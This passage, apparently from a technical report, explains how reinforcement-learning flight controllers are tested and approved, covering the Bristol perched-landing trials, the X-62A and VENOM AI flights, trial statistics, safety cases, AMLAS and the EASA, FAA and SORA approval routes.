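Trips also speed up development. In December 2022, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and its partners flew AI agents on the X-62A. One team could update an agent using flight data and fly the new version within hours, because the protection around it stayed the same.

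### The Bristol perched landing

Small fixed-wing drones usually need a runway or a lot of open ground to land. A bird can land in much less space by rearing up at the last moment, so that its wings stall and act as brakes. Researchers at the University of Bristol have tried to reproduce this with a modified foam model aircraft. Its wings sweep forwards and backwards in flight, which shifts the lift relative to the centre of mass and pitches the nose much harder than the small elevator can.

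At first, a network planned the control movements before the manoeuvre began. *Learning to Perform a Perched Landing on the Ground* (Waldock, Greatwood and colleagues, 2017) reports that the network's trajectories reached the ground at an average of 3.25 metres per second, compared with about 10 for a conventional landing.

In later versions a network controlled the aircraft during the manoeuvre. It received eight numbers: distance from the target, height, pitch angle, two velocities, pitch rate, wing sweep and elevator angle. At each step it chose one of seven rates of movement for the wings and one for the elevator. The manoeuvre began 40 metres from the target and 5 metres above it, with the motor off.

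The designers specified only the final state, in which the aircraft should be at the target, level and almost stationary. With $s_i$ for the five final errors, the reward was

$$R=\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(s_i/b_i)^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \sigma=0.4 .$$

The scales $b_i$ are 15 metres for distance, 5 metres for height, 20 degrees for pitch and 10 metres per second for each velocity. A perfect landing scores 0.99. Stopping 15 metres short scores 0.04 even if everything else is perfect, and landing 5 metres short at a forward speed of 6 metres per second scores 0.23. The team multiplied the terms because an earlier reward, which added them, gave high scores to flights that would not have reached the target intact.

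In the flight tests, an autopilot flew the aircraft round a racetrack pattern with its straight legs parallel to the wind. It aimed to reach a set waypoint at 13 metres per second, where it handed control of the wings and elevator to the network. A script shifted the coordinates so the network received the same starting position as in training. After the aircraft descended 5 metres, the autopilot took over again, recovered the aircraft and flew round for another attempt. The human pilot launched and landed the aircraft and could take over at any time.

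The landings therefore took place in mid-air, on a virtual ground. This allowed many attempts per battery but did not test the airflow near real ground or the impact of touchdown.

### Training with and without wind

The first Bristol networks had trained in still air and had trouble with wind. For *Reinforcement learning for a perched landing in the presence of wind* (2021), Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues added steady wind and turbulence to the simulator. In real flight, the networks trained with wind earned higher average rewards than those trained without it. Fletcher's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Application of Reinforcement Learning to the Flight Control*, reports that the networks trained with wind also finished closer to the desired final state.

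In *Improvements in learning to control perched landings*, Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tested whether more variation in training would help further. They started from a baseline controller that had apparently already been trained with wind, then added sensor noise, random accelerations, a communication delay of roughly 20 milliseconds, and variation in the starting speed and pitch. Each network trained on about a million simulated landing attempts, in headwinds of up to 8 metres per second. For each set-up, they trained five networks and flew the one with the best simulated score.

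| Session and controller | Attempts | Mean reward | Mean distance from target | Mean velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session: baseline | 22 | 0.006 | 15.7 m | 8.4 m/s |
| First session: extra variation | 20 | 0.011 | 19.0 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Second session: baseline | 25 | 0.008 | 20.8 m | 7.2 m/s |
| Second session: extra variation and improved training | 23 | 0.044 | 14.6 m | 6.0 m/s |
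| Second session: the same, with airspeed as an input | 8 | 0.036 | 20.8 m | 9.1 m/s |

The first session took place in variable winds with gusts of up to about 5 metres per second. The controller with extra variation appears to have beaten the baseline on reward, but its mean falls to 0.001 if one attempt that scored 0.248 is excluded. It also finished further from the target, with an average pitch error of 36 degrees compared with 5 for the baseline, and four of its attempts failed outright.

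The control movements explain much of the difference. The baseline first swept its wings back and dived, then swept them forward and raised its nose to slow down. The other network swept its wings forward and pitched up early. In many attempts the aircraft then lost lift and dropped almost vertically, short of the target. Fletcher and colleagues concluded that the aircraft had stalled early, which had not happened in simulation.

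Both manoeuvres were emergent, because the reward scored only the end of the flight. In simulation, networks trained with extra variation had averaged 0.113 and the baseline networks 0.099, so a designer relying on those scores would have chosen the manoeuvre that worked worse in real air. Domain randomisation helps only with the kinds of error that designers choose to vary, and here the extra variation covered noise, delay and starting conditions, but not the aerodynamic forces that determine when the wing stalls.

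### How large the reality gap was

The second session had steady winds of about 5 metres per second, gusting to 8. The best controller also had a larger network and better training settings, and it took the four most recent sets of readings as input. Like the baseline, it dived first and raised its nose later. On average it finished 6.2 metres closer to the target than the baseline did. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that improvement is about 2 to 10 metres.

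The difference in reward is less convincing. Four of the new controller's 23 attempts scored above 0.1, compared with one of the baseline's 25. If the controllers were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time. The baseline's distance error also changed by 5 metres between sessions, although the network was the same. Testers should therefore alternate between the controllers on the same day, so that they don't mistake the effect of a change in the weather for an improvement in the controller.

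The same flights give a rough measure of the reality gap. In simulation, the five networks with the best controller's set-up averaged 0.222 in a headwind of 4 metres per second and 0.090 at 6. The team flew only the best of the five, which averaged 0.044 in real winds of about 5 metres per second. The gap is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the simulated averages include the four weaker networks.

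Physical limits caused part of the shortfall. An aircraft flying at 13 metres per second into a headwind of 8 metres per second covers 5 metres of ground per second, so at that speed it needs eight seconds to cover 40 metres. It has no engine power and only 5 metres of height to lose, and every controller scored close to zero in simulation under these conditions. In the thesis, Fletcher went on to investigate using the throttle in high winds.

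The reality gap can be much smaller in gentler flight. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes field experiments with a network that controls a drone's attitude. Coates reports in a doctoral thesis that this network, trained in simulation, performed about as well as a conventional autopilot without further training in flight. Holding an attitude does not normally involve a deliberate stall, so errors in how the simulator models stalled flight would probably matter little.

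### AI agents in crewed fighters

The US Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) followed the same stages with a full-size jet. DARPA and the Air Force trained agents to dogfight in simulation. The agents consistently beat human pilots there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the agents' early victories may have depended on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real aircraft. The developers added such rules before live flight.

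In December 2022, agents from ACE and a related Air Force programme flew the X-62A in twelve tests against simulated opponents. In 2023, the X-62A flew against real F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes a progression from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never used the switch that disengages the AI.

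That is useful information about the pilots' decisions, but not a full safety record. The published accounts of the dogfights omit the number of automatic trips, the smallest separation on each flight and how often an agent broke a training rule, and the outcomes are classified. Space War quotes the ACE team as finding "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major issues. Without figures, nobody outside the programme can compare that gap with Bristol's.

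Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the X-62A has since made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet during eight flights, in a programme that ended in April 2026. The AI found its target with an infrared sensor, whereas human operators had locked on to the targets in earlier tests. A parallel programme tested rules that, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, should keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. The Air Force announced this evaluation but gave no results. X-62A testing should resume in early 2027 with more elaborate tests.

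In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 modified under the VENOM programme. Unlike the X-62A, which is a unique research aircraft, the VENOM aircraft come from the ordinary fleet. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control.

The VENOM team introduced one change at a time. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes simulations from 2024 onwards and months of ground tests. The team used flights in June 2026 to check that the modified aircraft worked properly, and an agent took control in July. The announcements establish that the flights happened and that the Air Force considered them successful, but neither gives the number of AI-controlled flights, the manoeuvres or the number of takeovers. DARPA plans to test several agents on these aircraft and later to fly more than one aircraft together.

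### What a few successes prove

The 95% bound for separate trials follows the same reasoning as the one for failure-free test hours. If a controller succeeds in all $n$ trials, its true success rate $p$ could be as low as the value for which $p^n=0.05$:

$$p=0.05^{1/n}.$$

The Guardrails flights succeeded in all 14 trials, which supports only the claim that the success rate is above about 81%. One failure among the 14 would lower that figure to 70%. Supporting a success rate of 99% takes 299 trials without a failure.

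The formula assumes independent trials, but flight trials are rarely independent. If a team flies seven trials on each of two calm days, and every success is due to the calm air, the team has learned little more than it would from two trials. Two successes support only a success rate above 22%.

If the 27 intercepts were the only ones attempted, and all were independent, they would support a success rate above about 89%. Counting each of the eight flights as one trial lowers that bound to about 69%. Both figures may be too high, because the announcement gives only the number of completed intercepts.

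Trials, like test hours, can be counted together only if the system stays the same. In ACE, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. This was a good way to learn quickly, but the flights can't all be counted as trials of the final version.

### Looking for trouble or for an average

To estimate how often the controller will succeed in service, testers should choose test conditions in the proportions expected there. To find unexpected behaviour, they should choose conditions near the edges of the operating domain or ones in which simulations gave odd results.

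Representative flights are poor at finding rare problems. If 2% of service flights meet strong gusts, a programme of 50 representative flights has a 36% chance of never meeting one. Provocative flights find such problems sooner but make the controller look worse than it will be on average in service.

A test programme can use both kinds of flight if it records them separately. Suppose a controller fails once in 50 flights in ordinary wind and three times in ten flights in strong gusts. Combining the results gives a failure rate of 4 in 60, or 6.7%. Weighting them by how common each condition is in service gives

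$$0.98\times\tfrac{1}{50}+0.02\times\tfrac{3}{10}\approx2.6\% .$$

The second figure is the better estimate for service, but it is still uncertain because there were so few flights. The three failures in gusts may matter more than either figure, because they could lead the operator to stop flying in gusts.

Early flights should put safety first. The Bristol team trained only for headwinds because tailwind attempts had gone badly in earlier flights, and they flew a racetrack pattern that kept the aircraft in line with the wind as far as possible. Restricting a test this way is sensible as long as nobody treats the results as evidence about crosswinds.

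### What a safety pilot changes

Gray told The Air Current that every AI flight on the X-62A had been rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16. The rating applied to an aircraft with safety trips and trained pilots on board, not to the AI alone.

A pilot who never intervenes still affects the test. The crew can decline to start in bad weather, notice smoke or another aircraft, and take over after a failure that the automatic system does not monitor. On a drone with nobody on board, a sensor, a backup controller or a person on the ground must do each of these jobs, and the radio link to that person may fail. These replacements also need testing, and one way is to let them do the work while a pilot watches and steps in only if they fail.

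A pilot can also react too slowly. If the 1,200 miles per hour in the ACE engagements was the closing speed, the gap between the two aircraft would have shrunk by 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot might only just recognise the danger in that time. Safety then depends mainly on the starting geometry, the rules of the exercise and the automatic systems.

Takeovers make the results harder to interpret, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Suppose a pilot takes over on four of 100 flights and no accident occurs. At 95% confidence, the accident rate without takeovers could be up to 3% if all four flights would have ended safely anyway, or up to about 9% if all four would have ended in accidents. Engineers can replay the four flights in simulation to estimate what would have happened, but the replay is only as accurate as the simulator. For an aircraft that will later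 fly without a pilot, it is safer to count every takeover as a failure until there is good evidence that it was unnecessary.

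## Assembling the case for approval and keeping it valid

By this point an applicant has a hazard analysis, simulation results, perhaps some proofs, an override and a record of test flights. An authority that took no part in the work must decide whether this is enough. Applicants usually present it as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The applicant divides one overall claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test report.

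### A safety case for a geofence

Suppose a delivery quadrotor with a learned controller may leave its geofence no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. When the drone comes within 35 metres of the fence, an override takes control and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The override may need half a second to act, and the measured position may be wrong by 3 metres. At a ground speed of 15 metres per second, the drone needs

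$$15\times0.5+\frac{15^2}{2\times5}+3=33\ \text{metres}$$

to stop, which leaves 2 metres to spare. A short safety case might contain these sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The override can stop the drone within 35 metres | Calculation, simulation and flights against a virtual fence | Ground speed stays below 15 m/s | A tailwind makes the drone faster |
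| The override acts within half a second | Code traced to requirements, timing tests on the flight computer | No other task delays it | Image processing overloads a shared processor |
| The position error stays below 3 metres | Comparison with surveyed points, a second sensor | Satellite reception is as good as in the tests | Tall buildings reflect the signals |
| The network never reaches the limit in a state from which the drone cannot brake | Simulation search, flight records | The search covered the harmful habits | The drone is already spinning or oscillating when the override starts |
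| The drone in service matches the one tested | Version records, pre-flight checks | Maintenance staff record every change | A replacement propeller gives less thrust |

Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. A defeater can make the conclusion false even if all the evidence is accurate. The braking tests may be flawless, but a tailwind of 5 metres per second raises the ground speed to 20 metres per second, and the drone then needs 53 metres to stop. The applicant could limit ground speed instead of airspeed, or make the override start earlier when the drone flies faster.

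The applicant also has to consider the override and the network together. If the network triggers the override once every ten hours, and the override fails once in 1,000 triggers, the drone leaves the geofence $0.1\times0.001=0.0001$ times per hour, which meets the target. By the arithmetic for failure-free trials, demonstrating the override's failure rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 triggers without a failure. If a different network triggers the same override once an hour, the drone will leave the geofence ten times as often.

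A safety case can be well organised and still wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that its long service record meant it was safe. It is therefore sensible to have someone other than the author try to refute each sub-claim before the authority sees the case.

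### AMLAS

The sub-claim about the network is the hardest to support. One method for supporting such claims is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published as guidance in 2021. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes AMLAS as six stages of safety work that run in parallel with development.

Engineers first decide which of the aircraft's safety requirements depend on the network. They turn these into requirements on the network, such as a maximum speed towards the fence at a given distance from it. They then specify the data, train the network, verify it, and test it again inside the complete aircraft. At each stage they fill in a template argument with the records they have produced. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which arrows link claims to evidence and assumptions. The completed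 templates form the network's part of the safety case.

York researchers wrote AMLAS for offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers and stops learning before it enters service. Reinforcement learning has no such set, because the network's own actions determine which situations it meets. The nearest equivalent is the simulator, with its reward and its range of random conditions, so the applicant would have to argue that these are correct and representative. The Delft simulator would not have met that standard because of its turning error. York researchers published an adaptation for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, in 2025. Aviation applicants will also have to do some adapting themselves because, according to the *Aviation* page of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, the programme's guidance contains only entries meant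 for any industry and nothing based on aviation research.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

A more general test comes from a group led by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted an alternative to prescribed processes such as DO-178C. NASA published an explanation of the result, the Overarching Properties, in 2019. An applicant has to show that a product has three properties:

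- **Intent:** the written definition of its intended behaviour is a correct and complete account of what people want from it.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity is the property most relevant to emergent behaviour. It allows a product to do more than anyone specified, as long as the extra behaviour is harmless. A drone that has learned to point its camera at the next gate would probably pass. For the Delft aircraft, the applicant would have to show that the continual swinging of the rudder does not wear out the rudder's motor, drain the battery or fatigue the tail. The substitution test by Van Hamersveld and colleagues would not be enough, because it suggests only that the swinging is unnecessary.

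The definition of innocuity refers to parts of the product, which suits conventional code better than a network. Nobody can identify the weights that make the rudder swing, so the applicant has to argue about behaviours instead, and can never be sure of having listed them all. An override helps because it limits the harm from unlisted behaviours, at least for the quantities it monitors. The Overarching Properties let the applicant choose the evidence, but no authority appears to have made them a standard route to approval.

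### Several aircraft at once

A safety case for one drone does not automatically extend to a group. Suppose a corridor is 60 metres wide, and every drone must stay 10 metres from each edge and 30 metres from other drones. Two drones can pass side by side in the 40 metres that remain. Three would need 60 metres, so if three meet, one has to slow down, climb or break a limit. This conflict would not arise in tests with two drones.

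AERoS adapts AMLAS to groups whose behaviour emerges from interaction. Its case study used ground robots, not aircraft. A group of wheeled robots stores and fetches jackets in a public cloakroom, and the engineers work through six stages:

1. **Scoping.** They describe the robots and their surroundings and identify hazards for the whole group, such as a blocked route. One robot's fault can spread through its neighbours, so the safety requirements apply to the group.
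2. **Requirements.** They set limits for normal operation, for partial faults and for the worst case. In a day without faults, for example, there must be no collision faster than 0.5 metres per second. Within 3 metres of a member of the public, a robot must travel at less than 0.25 metres per second.
3. **Data.** They specify the conditions that tests must cover and the information available to each robot, which might receive messages only from robots within 5 metres.
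4. **Behaviour.** They write rules for the individual robot, or use an optimisation algorithm to find them, until the group behaves as intended.
5. **Verification.** They choose a method to suit each requirement. Simulation or a physical test suits a broken wheel, while a mathematical model can give the probability that robots stand still for too long.
6. **Deployment.** They list the differences they expect between the tests and real use, then test the real group with a means of shutting down every robot.

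Some of the requirements would be very hard to check. One requires that fast collisions increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. Even if the normal rate were one collision a day, detecting an increase that small would take millions of simulated days. An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked nearly all of them in a simulator, but they acknowledge that they have not yet given a worked example of the whole process.

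AERoS is intended for any type of swarm, including airborne ones, but much would have to change for drones, including the emergency shutdown. Stopping every robot is usually safe on the ground, but stopping every drone's motors would make the whole swarm fall. Ordering all the drones to land could send them to the same few sites, so the emergency procedure would itself need testing as a group behaviour.

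### Comparing models, simulations and trials

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the cloakroom example again to check different kinds of evidence against each other. These were ground robots again, and they followed hand-written rules and moved partly at random, so this study didn't involve a learned controller either. Five robots searched a square arena, 3.7 metres across, for three carriers and took them to a deposit zone. Robots were not allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could enter an amber strip around it.

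The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also used the simulation results to build a mathematical model of the whole group. A program called a model checker explored this model exhaustively to calculate how likely the robots were to break each rule. Every method showed that the robots broke the fire-exit rule, but the real robots broke it for longer than those in the detailed simulator.

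| Average time per trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement that the rule was broken is convincing, since one real violation would have been enough to show it. The sizes of the differences are less certain because there were only five physical trials, and the cameras sometimes lost track of robots underneath carriers, once for almost 23 seconds.

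Agreement that the group was safe would have been much weaker evidence. After five trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The mathematical model also took its probabilities from the simulations, so any error in a simulator would have appeared in both. A drone developer who uses this approach should compare the simulated and measured margins as well as the pass-or-fail results, because a simulator can correctly predict a pass while overstating the margin.

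The comparison did improve the design process. In the model, robots spent more time avoiding each other than working, so they could all be busy without moving any jackets. The team proposed random time limits on avoidance and a radio beacon to keep robots away from the exit, but had not yet tested either.

### The official routes in late 2026

No civil authority appears to have finished rules for approving a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning. The approval routes below differ in legal force, and several apply to something other than the network.

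| Route | Status, October 2026 | Scope | Reinforcement learning | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 final; Issue 03 proposed | Guidance for AI across aviation | Added in Issue 03 | Not among the announced topics |
| EASA rulemaking | First proposal published | AI that assists or works with people | To follow later | Not among the announced topics |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard | In development | Process for developing learned components | Outside the planned first edition | Outside the planned first edition |
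| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Plan for assuring AI in aviation | No specific method | Treated separately from frozen systems |
| Drone risk assessment (SORA) | In use | The whole operation | No specific method | No specific method |
| US Defense Directive 3000.09 | Edition of January 2023 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Not excluded | Changes require new tests |

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has gone furthest towards guidance for learned controllers. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2). A proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA does not appear to have published a final version since. Concept papers are not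 binding, but EASA reports in its AI roadmap that it has applied them to certification projects through special conditions.

Issue 03 would not require an applicant to trace each output to a written requirement. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, the applicant instead shows that the system behaved acceptably within its declared operating domain, the conditions it was built for. The summary also describes an independent oversight system that can replace a watching human at Level 3. This resembles run-time assurance. A blog is a weak source for regulatory detail, so an applicant should rely on EASA's own text.

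The binding rules are further behind. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that it covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) at Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning to follow. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, and lists unmanned aircraft manufacturers among those affected. The controllers in earlier sections would fall outside the first proposal because of how they were trained. Many would probably also count as Level 3, since nobody can correct a quadrotor's motor commands in real time.

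The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a process standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as in development. The standard's planned first edition covers networks trained offline by supervised learning. A developer using reinforcement learning could use much of the process, such as controlling versions and verifying the installed network, but would have to negotiate the rest with the authority.

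The FAA's roadmap separates learned AI, whose behaviour is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change. A network with frozen weights counts as learned AI however it was trained. The roadmap favours gradual progress, starting with simpler and less critical uses. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, so an applicant cannot obtain approval by complying with it.

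Most European drone operators deal with a different system, described in *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)* (Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues, 2026). Low-risk flights fall in an "open" category and need no prior authorisation. The riskiest fall in a "certified" category and need certification similar to that of crewed aircraft. For the "specific" category between them, the operator must complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Autonomous flights are allowed only in the specific and certified categories.

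SORA estimates the danger to people on the ground and the chance of a mid-air collision, then sets safety objectives for the aircraft, the crew and the operation. It also covers how the operator will keep the drone inside its permitted volume, so the geofence argument would fit directly. Bolck and colleagues note that the existing rules do not yet explicitly address embedded AI. This may allow an operator to fly a learned controller over empty land by proving that the containment works, without proving much about the network. The same argument would be much harder to make over a city, where a drone can kill someone without leaving its geofence.

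Directive 3000.09 is a US military policy on weapons, not an airworthiness code, and it does not apply to unarmed drones. The 2023 edition calls for rigorous verification and realistic testing of hardware and software, including an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. It sets no method or pass mark for this analysis, so a programme has to decide what counts as a thorough search. If the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again to confirm that its safety features still work. The directive does not ban learning in service, but repeated testing would make continuous learning impractical. A developer should check for amendments since 2023.

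### Approving the network or trusting the monitor

These routes reflect a disagreement about what the authority should approve. One approach is to gather enough evidence about the learned component for the authority to approve it directly, which EASA and the SAE and EUROCAE committee are trying to make possible. The other is to treat the learned component as untrusted and get approval for a conventional monitor that can overrule it.

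Grosvenor and colleagues argue for the monitor. In their design, learned components propose actions, fixed rules check every important action against hard limits, and a validated physical model makes the final decision. They point out that a network's confidence in its own output is a poor safeguard because it shares the network's blind spots. They also cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault shared by every copy, and the established defence is a second system of different design. The same concern and defence apply to a fleet of drones with the same weights.

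Employees of a company presenting its own product overstate the agreement among regulators when they describe civil aviation's learning-assurance frameworks as placing learned components behind independent monitors. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also asks for evidence about the learned component itself, including its data, robustness and performance in unfamiliar conditions. A monitor could supplement this evidence, but EASA does not present it as a replacement.

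The geofence example shows why a monitor alone is not enough. How often the drone leaves its geofence depends on how often the network triggers the override, and the override can recover the drone only from states that its designers considered. In the two-dimensional simulations by Conrad and colleagues, some aircraft collided only after the network had regained control. A monitor also does not support the claim that the drone will deliver its parcel. Some tasks may have no simple monitor. For example, checking whether a camera image contains a person is about as hard as the network's original task.

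Direct approval has a weakness too, because nobody can yet show that a network is free of harmful learned behaviour. The monitor is therefore the better basis for approval where there are hard limits on measurable quantities, such as altitude or distance from a fence. Engineers can trace its code to requirements, and the proof of its backup manoeuvre remains valid when the network changes. The network still needs testing, but only for narrower claims that ordinary evidence can support, such as how often it triggers the override and whether it flies well after regaining control. This division also helps applicants now, because the authority can assess the monitor under existing standards while the rules for learned components are unfinished.

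### What to record and report in service

Approval depends on a prediction about future flights, and operators need to check that prediction. EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Bolck and colleagues also call for continuous monitoring.

The most useful record includes what the network received, what it commanded and what the aircraft did. Investigators also need the network's version number, the override's margin and status, any human takeover, the wind, the payload and recent repairs. For a controller with nineteen inputs and four outputs, recording these and fourteen other values 50 times a second takes only about 27 megabytes an hour. Camera images take far more, so an operator might keep them only for the seconds around an unusual event.

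Operators should compare these records with the numbers in the safety case. If the case assumes one override every ten hours, a fleet should have about ten in 100 hours. If that rate is correct, there is only about a 0.3% chance of 20 or more, so a count of 20 is a good reason to investigate even if every override worked.

Legal reporting duties start much later. US rules for small drones, for instance, require a report within ten days if an accident seriously injures someone, knocks them unconscious or causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A new habit that has not yet hurt anybody falls below this threshold. The operator and the developer therefore need their own agreement on which surprises to report, and the authority can make it a condition of approval. A workable agreement might distinguish these cases:

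- **Stop flying and report immediately:** the aircraft breaks a hard limit, the override acts late or fails, or a defeater in the safety case turns out to be true.
- **Report within days:** a pilot takes over, the override acts much more often than predicted, or the aircraft manoeuvres outside the range that simulation predicted.
- **Record and review:** the aircraft repeats a harmless manoeuvre that nobody specified or can explain.

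The last group matters because a behaviour may be harmless only under present conditions. For example, a rudder oscillation that is harmless in summer could become dangerous with ice on the tail. Since every aircraft carries the same network, a report from one operator is relevant to all of them.

### What a change invalidates

A change to the aircraft or its software may invalidate only part of the safety case. If the applicant has linked each sub-claim to its evidence and assumptions, they can use those links to identify which tests to repeat.

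| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Simulation searches, proofs about the network, its flight record, the override rate, behaviour after handback | Hazard analysis, override code, braking tests |
| Heavier payload or new propellers | Simulator validation, braking distance, tests of the network on the new airframe | Override code, most of the hazard analysis |
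| New position sensor | Error measurements, override timing, tests of the network with the new readings | Braking tests |
| Windier operating area | Anything that assumed the old wind limit | Code checks, timing tests |
| More aircraft in the group | Separation, shared landing sites, emergency procedures | Most tests of a single aircraft |

A change to the airframe can invalidate a claim even if the software stays the same. If a heavier camera reduces the quadrotor's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it needs almost 39 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but the override starts at 35 metres. The network may also control the heavier aircraft badly unless its training covered that much extra weight.

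After retraining a network, the developer should repeat all of its tests, even if the aim was to correct one small behaviour, because training can change every weight. The tests should include every situation in which an earlier version failed. The developer can also run the new network on the aircraft in shadow mode, where it receives real sensor readings while the old network keeps control. This reveals commands that differ sharply from the old network's, but it cannot show how the new network would fly, because the aircraft only encounters situations that arise under the old network's control.

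If a controller keeps learning in service, each update is a change of this kind, and there may be several a second. The practical alternative is to collect data in flight, retrain on the ground and release the result as a new version with its own evidence. If an operator introduces the new version gradually, old and new networks will share airspace for a while. A safety case based on groups of identical aircraft would not cover that mixture, so the operator must either test the two versions together or keep them apart.
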